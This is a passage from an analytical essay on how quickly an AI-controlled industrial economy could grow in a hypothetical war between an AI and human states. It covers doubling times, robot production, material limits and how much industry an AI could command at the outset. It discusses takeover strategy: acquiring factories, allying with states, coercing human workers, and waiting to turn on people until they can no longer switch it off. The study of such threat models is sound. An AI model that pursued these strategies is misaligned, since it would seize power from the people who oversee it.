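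Living things show that self-reproduction can take much less than a year. Davidson and Hadshar note that under good conditions, fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. They chose animals with brains because an industry needs machines that can respond to their surroundings and do complicated work. They called doubling times of days or weeks an upper bound on speed, but Davidson withdrew the phrase after a reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest design. The fastest possible industry might double more quickly than fruit flies do, or more slowly if nothing as simple as a fly could rebuild an economy.

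Animals have an easier task than industry in one respect, as another reader of the Forethought note pointed out. They eat complex molecules that other organisms have already made, whereas industry has to extract metals from rock. Davidson replied that duckweed, a floating plant that makes its own food from sunlight, also doubles in days. But duckweed needs little metal and absorbs it already dissolved in water, and neither duckweed nor rats can smelt aluminium. These examples show that complicated things can reproduce in weeks, but they give no reason to expect factories to do so in the next few decades.

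Even an industry that doubled slowly would eventually reach the limits of the planet. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots as energy-efficient as people. They assume that about 100,000 humanoids existed in 2025, so the number could double 30 times before reaching that limit, far more than a military race would require.

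### Running short of materials

Critics of the one-year estimate often argue that raw materials would run short well before the year was up. As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment for each tonne. Part 1 tests this by raising the amount of capital that mines and wells require. The economy doubles in 11 months with the original amount, 12 months with twice as much, 17 with five times as much, and 26 with ten times as much.

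Most of this effect comes from oil and gas. Metals matter much less, because iron is abundant and mining is a small part of the economy. Copper has the tightest supply of the bulk metals. Ore mined today contains about 0.5 per cent copper, down from 2 per cent in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy five times the present size would need twice as much mining capital per tonne. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the parts would be somewhat larger.

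Oil is a firmer limit. The world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and the rest could not supply the energy to build much more than one additional copy of today's capital stock. Binder replies that the economy could switch to electricity. At the costs expected for 2030, it would double in about 17 months on nuclear power and 18 months on solar power with batteries. Coal would last much longer. Burning it would be catastrophic for the climate, but an AI that did not care about the climate might do so anyway.

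New mines also take a long time to open. In the comments on the Forethought note, a critic cited averages of more than a decade to find and assess a deposit, almost two years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson answered that a three-year wait does not mean a three-year doubling time, since an industry that doubled every year could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. The arithmetic is right, but resources committed to a mine for three years could otherwise have grown eightfold. The economy could forgo that growth only because mining is such a small share of the total, and only if the deposits had already been found.

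Davidson also argued that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found new sources and substitutes. Another commenter objected that scarce land limited populations for most of human history. The modern record fits Davidson's claim better, but it covers a much smaller expansion than ten or fifteen further doublings would bring.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

All of these estimates assume full automation. Binder also considers a case in which people still have to do one task in 20. Workers who had lost their other jobs could move into that task, and output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* (2023) similarly concludes from an economic model that rapid automation could bring a surge in growth even if people still did some of the work.

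This reply works well for a peaceful economy but poorly for an AI at war with human states. It depends on the freed workers being willing to work for the AI, able to learn the remaining tasks, and in the right place. If those workers sided with the human states, a single task that no machine could do might halt a chain of production, however small its share of the work.

Binder's results therefore depend on a condition that cannot be tested with input-output tables. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. In Part 1, Binder similarly concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never comes.

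## How long would it take for such growth to begin?

Binder's doubling times apply to an economy whose machines can already do every job and whose industries are in the right proportions, and neither is true today. Machines would first have to take over all the work, and forecasts for that range from less than a decade to never. The industries that make machinery, metals and electricity would then have to catch up with the rest, which Binder estimates would take four to five years.

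### Why the first doubling is the slowest

Suppose an economy has 100 plants, of which 90 make consumer goods and 10 build new plants. Each of the 10 completes one plant a year, and every new plant also builds plants. The number of plant-builders doubles every year, but the total grows more slowly at first, from 100 to 110, 130, 170 and 250. The total takes about three and a half years to double, another year and a half to double again, and 1.2 years to double a third time. The first doubling is slow only because so few of the plants build other plants at the start.

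The American economy has the same problem, since it makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools that a rapid expansion would need. Binder modelled the transition with 71 industries instead of 398 to keep the calculation manageable. The model assumes that machines do all the work from the first day. A planner chooses how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more, but can invest only what is left after industries have covered their own inputs, replaced worn-out equipment and kept consumption at today's level.

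Energy is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is little to redirect towards it, and power stations need a lot of capital. The table shows how many years energy output takes to double in the model.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present operating hours | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Robots and computing cost money, present hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
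| Robots and computing cost money, plants run day and night | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling far more than free labour does. The supply of robots is not the main constraint either. If plants never stop and robots cost $30,000 each, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

The planner's final goal makes little difference to what it should build in the early years. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the motorway, even if it is slightly out of the way. An AI that wanted as many weapons as possible in ten years should therefore build machinery and power stations first and switch to weapons near the end, though it could do so only if nobody attacked it in the meantime.

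Binder also worked out how much the start depends on the initial investment. Suppose investors put a fraction *f* of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a continuous rate *g*. If each unit of yearly output requires *k* units of capital, the economy's total output doubles after

ln(1 + *gk*/*f*) / *g* years

With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, the formula gives 4.5 years if investors contribute 13 per cent of national output, about what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment. If they contribute only 0.1 per cent, it gives 12.5 years. (Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years.) Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only eight years, because the sector's own growth soon exceeds what it receives. But the formula assumes that the rest of the economy keeps supplying goods throughout.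 If a war cut off that supply early, the sector would have to grow from whatever it had received by then.

It would probably still need people at that stage. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers during the boom, and thinks more people might work in factories for a while.

### Construction lags, saving and old buildings

The results above assume that a power station starts working as soon as someone pays for it. Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, given that the fastest builders finish large industrial plants in about six months. If plants run day and night, this lag lengthens the time to the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four. The next table adds limits on saving. Each cell gives the years to the first doubling, then the additional years to the second.

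| Maximum share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

A lag of half a year looks optimistic for electricity. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that a new power station typically takes several years to build and a high-voltage line seven to ten years or more, and that buyers wait two to four years for large transformers. Much of the delay to power lines comes from permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits, which a government at war could suspend and a hostile AI would ignore. The wait for transformers comes from a shortage of manufacturing capacity, which would have to grow before deliveries could speed up. The one-year column may therefore be the better guide to the first few years, even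 if later construction is faster.

In the model, reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. The other 30 per cent consists of things people consume now, such as restaurant meals and medical care. An AI that built weapons would still slow its growth, because weapons would compete with new factories for metal and machinery.

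Repurposing existing capital, as American car makers did when they converted their plants to arms production in 1942, might give an AI only a slightly faster start. Binder let the planner demolish buildings and equipment and recover part of their value, but even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, energy output doubled only a few months sooner. Most existing capital is already used to make things that people need, and most of what a fast-growing economy could spare is housing, which is little use for building factories. An AI that didn't care about living standards could take over more of the working capital, but much of the existing capital would still be housing. Conversion worked in 1942 because the government wanted trucks and aircraft engines, which car makers could help to produce, but few buildings of any kind can be turned into power stations.

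The model also leaves out the time it would take investors to react and builders to learn automated construction. On the other hand, it starts from today's economy, which might become much more automated before machines could do everything. Binder doesn't estimate either effect.

### How fast people could build the first robots

The first robots would have to come from factories that people run. Denain and Rivière study how fast robot production could grow at this stage if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. In the scenario behind the 2030 estimates below, demand for robots surges at the end of 2027.

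| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate by end of 2030, clearly achievable | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
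| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Denain and Rivière expect production of humanoid robots to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 on current trends. To reach 5 or 10 million a year three years later, production would have to double every six to eight months, about as fast as American military aircraft production grew between 1939 and 1942. Reaching more than 15 million a year in that time would take unusual luck.

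The first delay would come from building new factories. In China, builders can finish one in six to nine months if everything goes well, but they usually take ten to twelve. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but converting a car factory can take as little as six to ten months. Much of 2028 would therefore be spent building capacity, leaving only about two years of rapid production before the end of 2030.

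Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and staffing them would take 40,000 to 120,000. These are small numbers for a large country, but they cover only final assembly. The floor space needed is also a guess, which assumes that the American firm Agility Robotics will come close to its target of 10,000 robots a year at a plant that now makes between 150 and 500.

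The tightest limit on parts is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid uses six, so current supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other products use them. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, a type common in elbows, because about 2 million are made a year and each robot uses four. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

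This limit looks temporary. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, but unlike chips they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

The projection assumes human engineers and managers and leaves out robots that help build more robots. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to speed up production, but only after the first few waves, when many were already at work. An AI that stopped cooperating with people before then would lose the factories making its workforce.

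### Robot production in 2026

Humanoid robot output has kept growing quickly, although estimates differ. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). The market analysts IDC counted almost 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). A Chinese industry report put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The analysts may define humanoids differently.

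Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 for the full year, roughly three times Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025. At that rate, the number would double about every seven months, only slightly slower than the trend they called anomalous.

Few of these robots do factory work. Manufacturing took 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, and warehouses and logistics took 5 per cent. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). In April, IDC (2026), which expects no sudden leap in what robots can do, forecast just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, a tenth or less of Denain and Rivière's higher estimate.

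### When could machines do without people?

Everything so far assumes that robots can already do the work. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI will be able to sustain and expand itself without people. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

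Lee's main reason is that robots have taken longer to spread than he expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small wheeled robots that delivered lunch on a university campus in Virginia. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has since grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable humanoid prototype to 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots.

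Building that many need not take so long. If factories were making 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and output doubled annually, they would make another 100 million in about three years. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts. His forecast depends more on whether the robots would be good enough to justify building so many.

The weakest of Lee's objections seems to be that robots have poor hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is still hard for robots. But Cotra suspects that humanoids are held back more by poor control than by poor bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. As some evidence for this, Binder notes that people have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and that surgeons operate through remote-controlled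 machines. An AI could also mount tools directly on a robot's arm. Lee himself concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs.

Repair is a more serious problem. A cut finger heals, and a person can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth using. Cotra replies that trends in cost and production would show whether the problem was being solved, and that AI might develop machines closer to living tissue, which would bypass today's robots. Lee thinks such technology could take decades to invent.

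A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs roughly ten times as much per year of work. In Binder's growth model, making robots and chips ten times as expensive lengthened the doubling time from 11 months to 18. This suggests that robots that lasted months instead of years would slow an AI-run industry's growth without stopping it. Robots that lasted a week would be far outside the range Binder tested.

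Lee's next objection is about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could learn the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee doubts that the incentive is strong, since replacing the staff might not make a factory run much faster. Cotra answers that AI companies need many more chip factories, and that a shortage of experts is one obstacle to building them. Lee agrees that people will try. Cotra's argument is convincing for chips, but much less so for the thousands of minor industries that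 chip factories depend on, where automation would make less money.

The jobs that remained would also be scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned to write essays and computer code together. Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, with a person nearby to carry parts and fix breakdowns, because that is cheaper. He thinks this could automate 95 to 99 per cent of the work and still leave people essential.

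An AI might not need to be completely self-sufficient to fight a war. Cotra argues that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, it might be able to coerce them or find willing helpers. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he doubts they would put up with it.

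Cotra would push back her forecast if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee says that rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The number of humanoids did grow rapidly in 2026. But Lee reasons that companies would buy them in large numbers only if the robots could replace workers, and a robot that greets visitors in a park is little evidence of that.

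### Objections to rapid growth

Economists were debating similar questions before the current robot boom. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could raise world economic growth to 30 per cent a year, a rate that would double output every two years and eight months. They judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, and estimated about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century.

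They took regulation seriously but doubted it could last. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machinery exports. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway. Binder similarly argues that if one country banned automated industry, another would profit from allowing it. He also calls a few years' delay in adoption a rounding error, given that human-level AI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a history of economic growth, but a few years could decide the outcome of a war.

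Another objection is that some tasks might resist automation for a long time. Suppose people still have to do a fraction *f* of all tasks, and workers from the automated tasks move into the remaining ones. Let *σ*, a number between 0 and 1, measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Even with unlimited machine labour for everything else, output can then rise only by a factor of

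(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

If one task in 20 needs people and tasks can't substitute for one another at all (*σ* = 0), output can grow 20-fold, as in Binder's example. If a quarter of tasks need people and *σ* is one third, output can grow only eightfold. Over ten years, that is 23 per cent a year, below the 30 per cent threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this might happen if AI proved too unreliable to work unsupervised, but considered it unlikely.

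The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replied that their main result depends on a fragile assumption. In the simplest such model, output grows in proportion to capital, which now includes AI workers. If each addition to capital yields even slightly less output than the one before, growth eventually slows. The essay adds that research is getting harder, and that if owners spent all their income on more machines, they would produce more than people wanted to buy and profits would collapse.

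These criticisms have less force against Binder's later calculation, which assumes no new research. It does assume that doubling both factories and inputs doubles output, but that is plausible for several doublings as long as raw materials last. A lack of customers could well hold back a market economy, but it would not stop an AI that wanted factories for their own sake or for war. A later review by the economists Trammell and Korinek supports Binder's emphasis on production. They conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

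Mining is the objection most relevant to when growth could begin. Davidson's reply, that a growing industry could keep starting more mines, describes an industry that is already growing fast. At first, the only new mines to open would be those begun years earlier, and paying more would not make later ones open much sooner. But building a mine takes 2.6 years on average, and the first doubling of the economy would be slow enough that mines begun on the first day at known deposits could be producing before it was complete. Deposits not yet found would come too late to contribute to that doubling.

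## How much industry could an AI command at the outset?

Who would be ahead also depends on how much industry the AI controls when the conflict begins. If that industry doubles every year, it takes more than three years to grow tenfold, so an AI that started with a tenth as much would reach any given size more than three years later.

Starting capacity is the industrial output the AI controls when the conflict begins, as a share of the human surge ceiling. Suppose the AI holds a share *a* of world industry, and people hold the rest and can turn a fraction *c* of it over to arms. Then

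starting capacity = *a* / (*c* × (1 − *a*))

If people could redirect half of their industry to wartime production, an AI with 10 per cent of the world's industry would start at 22 per cent of people's maximum wartime output. Each factory the AI took from people would raise the AI's output and lower theirs.

| What the AI has | Share of world industrial output | Starting capacity, if people can turn half their industry to arms |
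|---|---|---|
| Computing power and money, but no factories | about 0 | about 0 |
| Firms and plants it owns or manages | 0.3–3% | 0.6–6% |
| The industry of a state or group that sides with it | 1–30% | 2–86% |
| Most of a major economy, already under its management | 10–20% | 22–50% |

These shares are rough guesses that use manufacturing as a stand-in for all industry. China makes around 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods and the United States around 15 per cent. An AI with China on its side would therefore start near the top of the third row, and one with the United States at about 35 per cent of the human ceiling. The range in the last row is for an AI with two thirds of either country's industry. The figures assume that all other states fight together. If some stayed out, the human ceiling would be lower.

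### How much production runs without people in 2026

The world has 5 million industrial robots, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so annual installations would grow by about 7 per cent a year. China accounted for 59 per cent of installations in 2025.

People still far outnumber robots. In 2024, Western Europe had 267 robots per 10,000 employees, North America had 204 and Asia had 131 (Demaitre 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). Even in Western Europe, that is one robot for every 37 employees. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes for a robot that never stops, robots would do about 10 per cent of the combined work of people and robots in Western Europe, and 5 per cent in Asia. The count leaves out machine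 tools and other automatic equipment, but people load, adjust and repair most of that.

Factories that are close to fully automated still have some staff. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says that someone in such factories still picks things up and puts them down. Denain and Rivière report that Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at its humanoid robot plant. If the plant reaches its target of 10,000 robots a year, it will make 20 per employee.

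Robot counts also don't measure how much production AI directs, since a welding arm that repeats a fixed program counts the same as one controlled by an AI. The IFR credits AI with making robots more capable and easier to program, but running whole plants would require much more. Few of the humanoid robots shipped in 2026 work in factories. An AI that turned against people today would therefore start with almost no industry that could keep running without them.

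### Computing power, money and firms

An AI would probably have great intellectual ability before it controlled much industry. Forethought expects AI to automate mental work first, because there is far more data on how people do it and because it avoids the frictions of the physical world. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies almost immediately, but would need years to make millions of robots.

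*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional account, written as a forecast, of how a company's AI might become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every kind of mental work. The industrial part of the scenario begins then. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks the AI would ask for money, government support and factories, and would get all three. Investors would be eager, and a government that feared falling behind China would not want to delay. On factories, he notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car makers except Tesla put together.

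That comparison shows how much capital AI can attract, but a company's market value is not cash, and it belongs to the shareholders. An AI could also buy factories only as long as people were willing to sell them and courts upheld the sales. If it had only computers and a bank balance when a war began, it would have no industry, and governments could freeze its accounts.

If the AI spent the money before the conflict, it could own a small share of industry. By Forethought's corrected figures, American manufacturing adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year, or 48 cents for each dollar of physical capital. At that ratio, $100 billion of plant would add about $48 billion of value a year, and $1 trillion about $480 billion. If the United States accounts for 15 or 16 per cent of world manufacturing, those amounts are about 0.3 and 3 per cent of the world total. Managing plants for other owners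 could let an AI control more industry for less money, but the owners could dismiss it.

### A state's industry, or an economy under AI management

An AI would gain far more industry from a state that sided with it than it could buy. China would provide the most, and its lead over other countries is greater in robots than in output. Chinese manufacturers have around 2 million industrial robots, about two fifths of the world's stock, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A small state or an armed group might provide 1 per cent of world industry or less.

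The allied state would still have to feed and house its own people. If it too could switch only half of its industry to arms production, the starting capacities in that row of the table would halve, to between 1 and 43 per cent. The AI would also depend on a government that might change its mind, and on workers who might not share the government's loyalties.

In the last case, no state needs to take the AI's side. Companies and governments have already let it manage most of an economy because it does this better or more cheaply than people. It plans production, orders materials and directs the machines, while people still own the plants and many work in them. How much of this industry the AI could keep in a conflict depends on how far controlling a plant's software can substitute for physically holding the plant.

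People on site can cut the power, stop repairing machines or refuse to unload deliveries, and soldiers can blockade the roads. In *AI 2027*, the AI avoids openly turning against people at the end of 2027, when they still have the stronger armed forces and could probably switch it off.

Suppose an AI manages 20 per cent of world industry when a conflict begins, and people shut down nine tenths of those plants. The AI would keep 2 per cent, and its starting capacity would fall from 50 per cent to 5. The shutdown would hurt people too, because they would lose 18 per cent of world industry until they could run the idle plants themselves. That might take a long time if the managers had left years earlier and nobody had written down what they knew. The table's figures are for the last day of peace, and an AI that relied on unwilling people would lose much of its share within days.

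### People who work under AI direction

An AI with few robots could still raise output by directing human workers. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the opening stage of an industrial explosion. Manual workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI would watch the work, advise each person and coordinate large projects in real time, and use the recordings to improve whole factories. This needs no progress in robotics, so it could begin well before robots could replace the workers.

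Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output to about ten times today's level. The online version of the Forethought note says this could happen "within a few years". The tenfold estimate comes from multiplying three gains, each of which looks high.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | A more cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive individual workers | 2× | 1.3–1.6× |
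| Better-run firms | 3× | 1.2× |
| More people in manual work | 2× | 1.3–1.5× |
| All together | 12×, rounded to 10× | 2–3× |

The figure for individual workers comes from studies of how much output varies within a firm. A worker three standard deviations above the average, a level only about one in 700 reaches, produced 1.6 times as much as the average worker in one study and 1.9 times as much in another. To double output, an AI would have to bring the average worker slightly above this level. Some of the difference must come from strength, dexterity and years of practice, which instructions can't supply, and on an assembly line a fast worker still has to wait for slow machines. The cautious range assumes that AI closes between half and all of the gap found in the first study.

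The gain from better-run firms is the least convincing. Davidson and Hadshar found that firms two standard deviations above the average were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, and they credit AI management with a threefold improvement. But productive firms may also have newer equipment, better locations and better workers, so multiplying this gain by the gain per worker counts some of the improvement twice. Binder assumes, more modestly, that AI could close about a third of the gap between average plants and the best ones, which would raise output by about 17 per cent.

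The last doubling would come from office workers who lost their jobs to AI and took up manual work. They would need machines and materials as well as instructions. Factories that run a single shift could add a second to use their machines for longer. The median American aircraft plant increased its running hours by about half during the Second World War. Smelters and power stations already run day and night, so the supply of metal and electricity would grow more slowly than the workforce.

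A tenfold rise in output in a few years, without much new plant, would be far beyond anything on record. American manufacturing took five years to triple its output between 1938 and 1943, even though it started with idle factories and millions of unemployed people. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that AI might teach people to outperform today's best workers, and that nobody has measured what such close coordination could achieve.

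Any such gain would also happen only once, as Davidson and Hadshar accept, because people can work only so efficiently. It would therefore resemble a wartime surge more than compounding growth. States with AI systems they trusted could direct their own workers in the same way, which would increase how much humans could produce in a surge. An AI at war with people might gain less from the method than its opponents, because its workers could walk out.

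### Could car factories switch to robots?

Car factories are the most obvious existing plants for an AI to use, since they already assemble motors, batteries and electronics in large numbers. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates how many robots they could make. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. The same weight of humanoid robots, at about 80 kilograms each, would be 1.7 billion machines. Todd assumed that conversion would be only half as efficient, rounded the result to a billion robots a year, and suggested that reaching that rate might take less than five years. Without the car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

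Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, responded with guesses for two cases. In the first, people run everything and treat humanoids as the key to winning a war. From a quick look at wartime aircraft figures, Kokotajlo guessed that output could grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. In the second, superintelligent AI directs the effort and governments waive the usual rules. The AI might need a week to design the robots and plan how to refit existing factories, and six months to reach a million robots a year. Kokotajlo guessed that output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

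Todd broadly agreed with the human-only guess, though he pointed out that wartime production never grew tenfold every year for five years. American tank output came closest, but its steep growth lasted only two years. Ukraine's drone output grew even faster at first but soon slowed to about a doubling a year. Neither increase was anywhere near the 100,000-fold that Kokotajlo's guess requires.

Todd's estimate by weight is also doubtful, because a robot packs many joints and motors into 80 kilograms. Using floor space instead, Denain and Rivière estimate that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year and that a humanoid plant would make about 0.09 robots. At those rates, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's total. The 0.09 figure rests on one company's target, and better designs might fit more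 production into the same space, but a tenfold improvement is a lot to assume.

Final assembly might not be the limit anyway. One reader told Todd that factories are seldom the bottleneck, because each car plant depends on several layers of suppliers and stops when a shipment of parts doesn't arrive. The reader added that machines with many precise joints are still built by hand, and that mass production would take 20 years. That now looks too pessimistic, since manufacturers shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026. But the point about suppliers holds up. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough servo motors for about 4.5 million humanoids a year and enough torque sensors for 1.25 million, even if humanoids get the entire supply. A billion robots would need about 220 times the motors and 800 times the sensors now made in a year.

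Kokotajlo based the superintelligence guess on how much faster some companies work than others. He estimated that the rocket company SpaceX moves about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and that a superintelligence should be at least five times as fast as SpaceX. Todd found another fivefold speed-up plausible. It would shorten a five-year programme to Kokotajlo's figure of one year.

The result depends heavily on how long people would take without AI. Denain and Rivière think people could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year about three years after demand surged. If output then doubled every year, it would reach a billion about ten years after the surge. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to two years if every step sped up equally, but an AI can shorten design and planning far more easily than the time concrete takes to set or machine tools take to arrive.

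### The industrial zones of *AI 2027*

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI gains its industry with people's consent. By mid-2028 a superintelligence advises the American government, while a much less capable AI, only mildly superhuman at the start of the year, advises China's. Each persuades its government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs work there for very high pay. The AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. Some of the new capacity makes weapons or consumer goods, but most of it is used to expand capacity further.

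In the scenario, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. That is about one eightieth of what Kokotajlo guessed for a similar interval after superintelligence, but more than Denain and Rivière's higher estimate for human managers, and the scenario reaches that rate in about a third of the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligence would convert existing industry about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War, which they call a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

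Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the scenario supposes a superintelligence could do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three, and he admits he is sceptical. He cites Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, which reached a bomber an hour about three years after the government asked for it. The example supports his doubts, because the plant produced almost nothing for two years even though Ford had money, government backing and experienced managers.

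In the scenario, a fully independent zone economy doubles in about a year. Part of the evidence is an estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. This comparison leaves out the steel mills, mines and power stations that supply the factory, and it treats making cars as equivalent to making factories. Binder's calculation includes those supplying industries and gives a similar doubling time, so the one-year figure is more credible than the Tesla comparison alone would make it. The scenario's zones grow even faster at first because they can buy goods and old equipment from the human economy. This advantage shrinks as the zones outgrow what people can supply.

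By 2030 the zones have spread around the world and across parts of the ocean, and the AI turns on people only then. If it held half of the world's industry by that point, its starting capacity would be twice the human surge ceiling, and the production race would already be decided. The story therefore supports the idea that the decisive period comes before any fighting, while governments, investors and workers can still refuse to help the zones grow.

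The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Full automation here means an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. These changes affect when an industrial build-up might start, but not how fast factories could grow.

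The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also from 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Under its plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal also limits robot production, yet the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the middle of that decade. The plan aims to keep the changes reversible and to spread power widely. But if so few people worked, machines would do most of the work in a major economy several years before superintelligence arrived.

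## Which supplies would it still need from people?

An economy in which machines did most of the work could still depend on people for a few goods. If people stopped supplying those goods, the AI's growth might stall even with plenty of factories and robots.

An input is a chokepoint if production needs it, few suppliers make it, and replacing it takes a long time. Even two years is long for an industry that doubles every year. Steel is not a chokepoint because hundreds of firms make it. The precision gears in humanoid robots come closer, but factories could probably make at least ten times as many by 2030.

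It also matters whether production uses the input up. A power station without gas stops at once, while a data centre that can't buy new chips keeps running on the old ones. Cutting off fuel can therefore shut an industry down, but cutting off chips mainly stops it from growing.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced chips are the clearest case. Google and other companies design their own AI chips but rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. In her debate with Lee, Cotra calls TSMC the bottleneck and says it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. TSMC relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and they took about two decades to develop.

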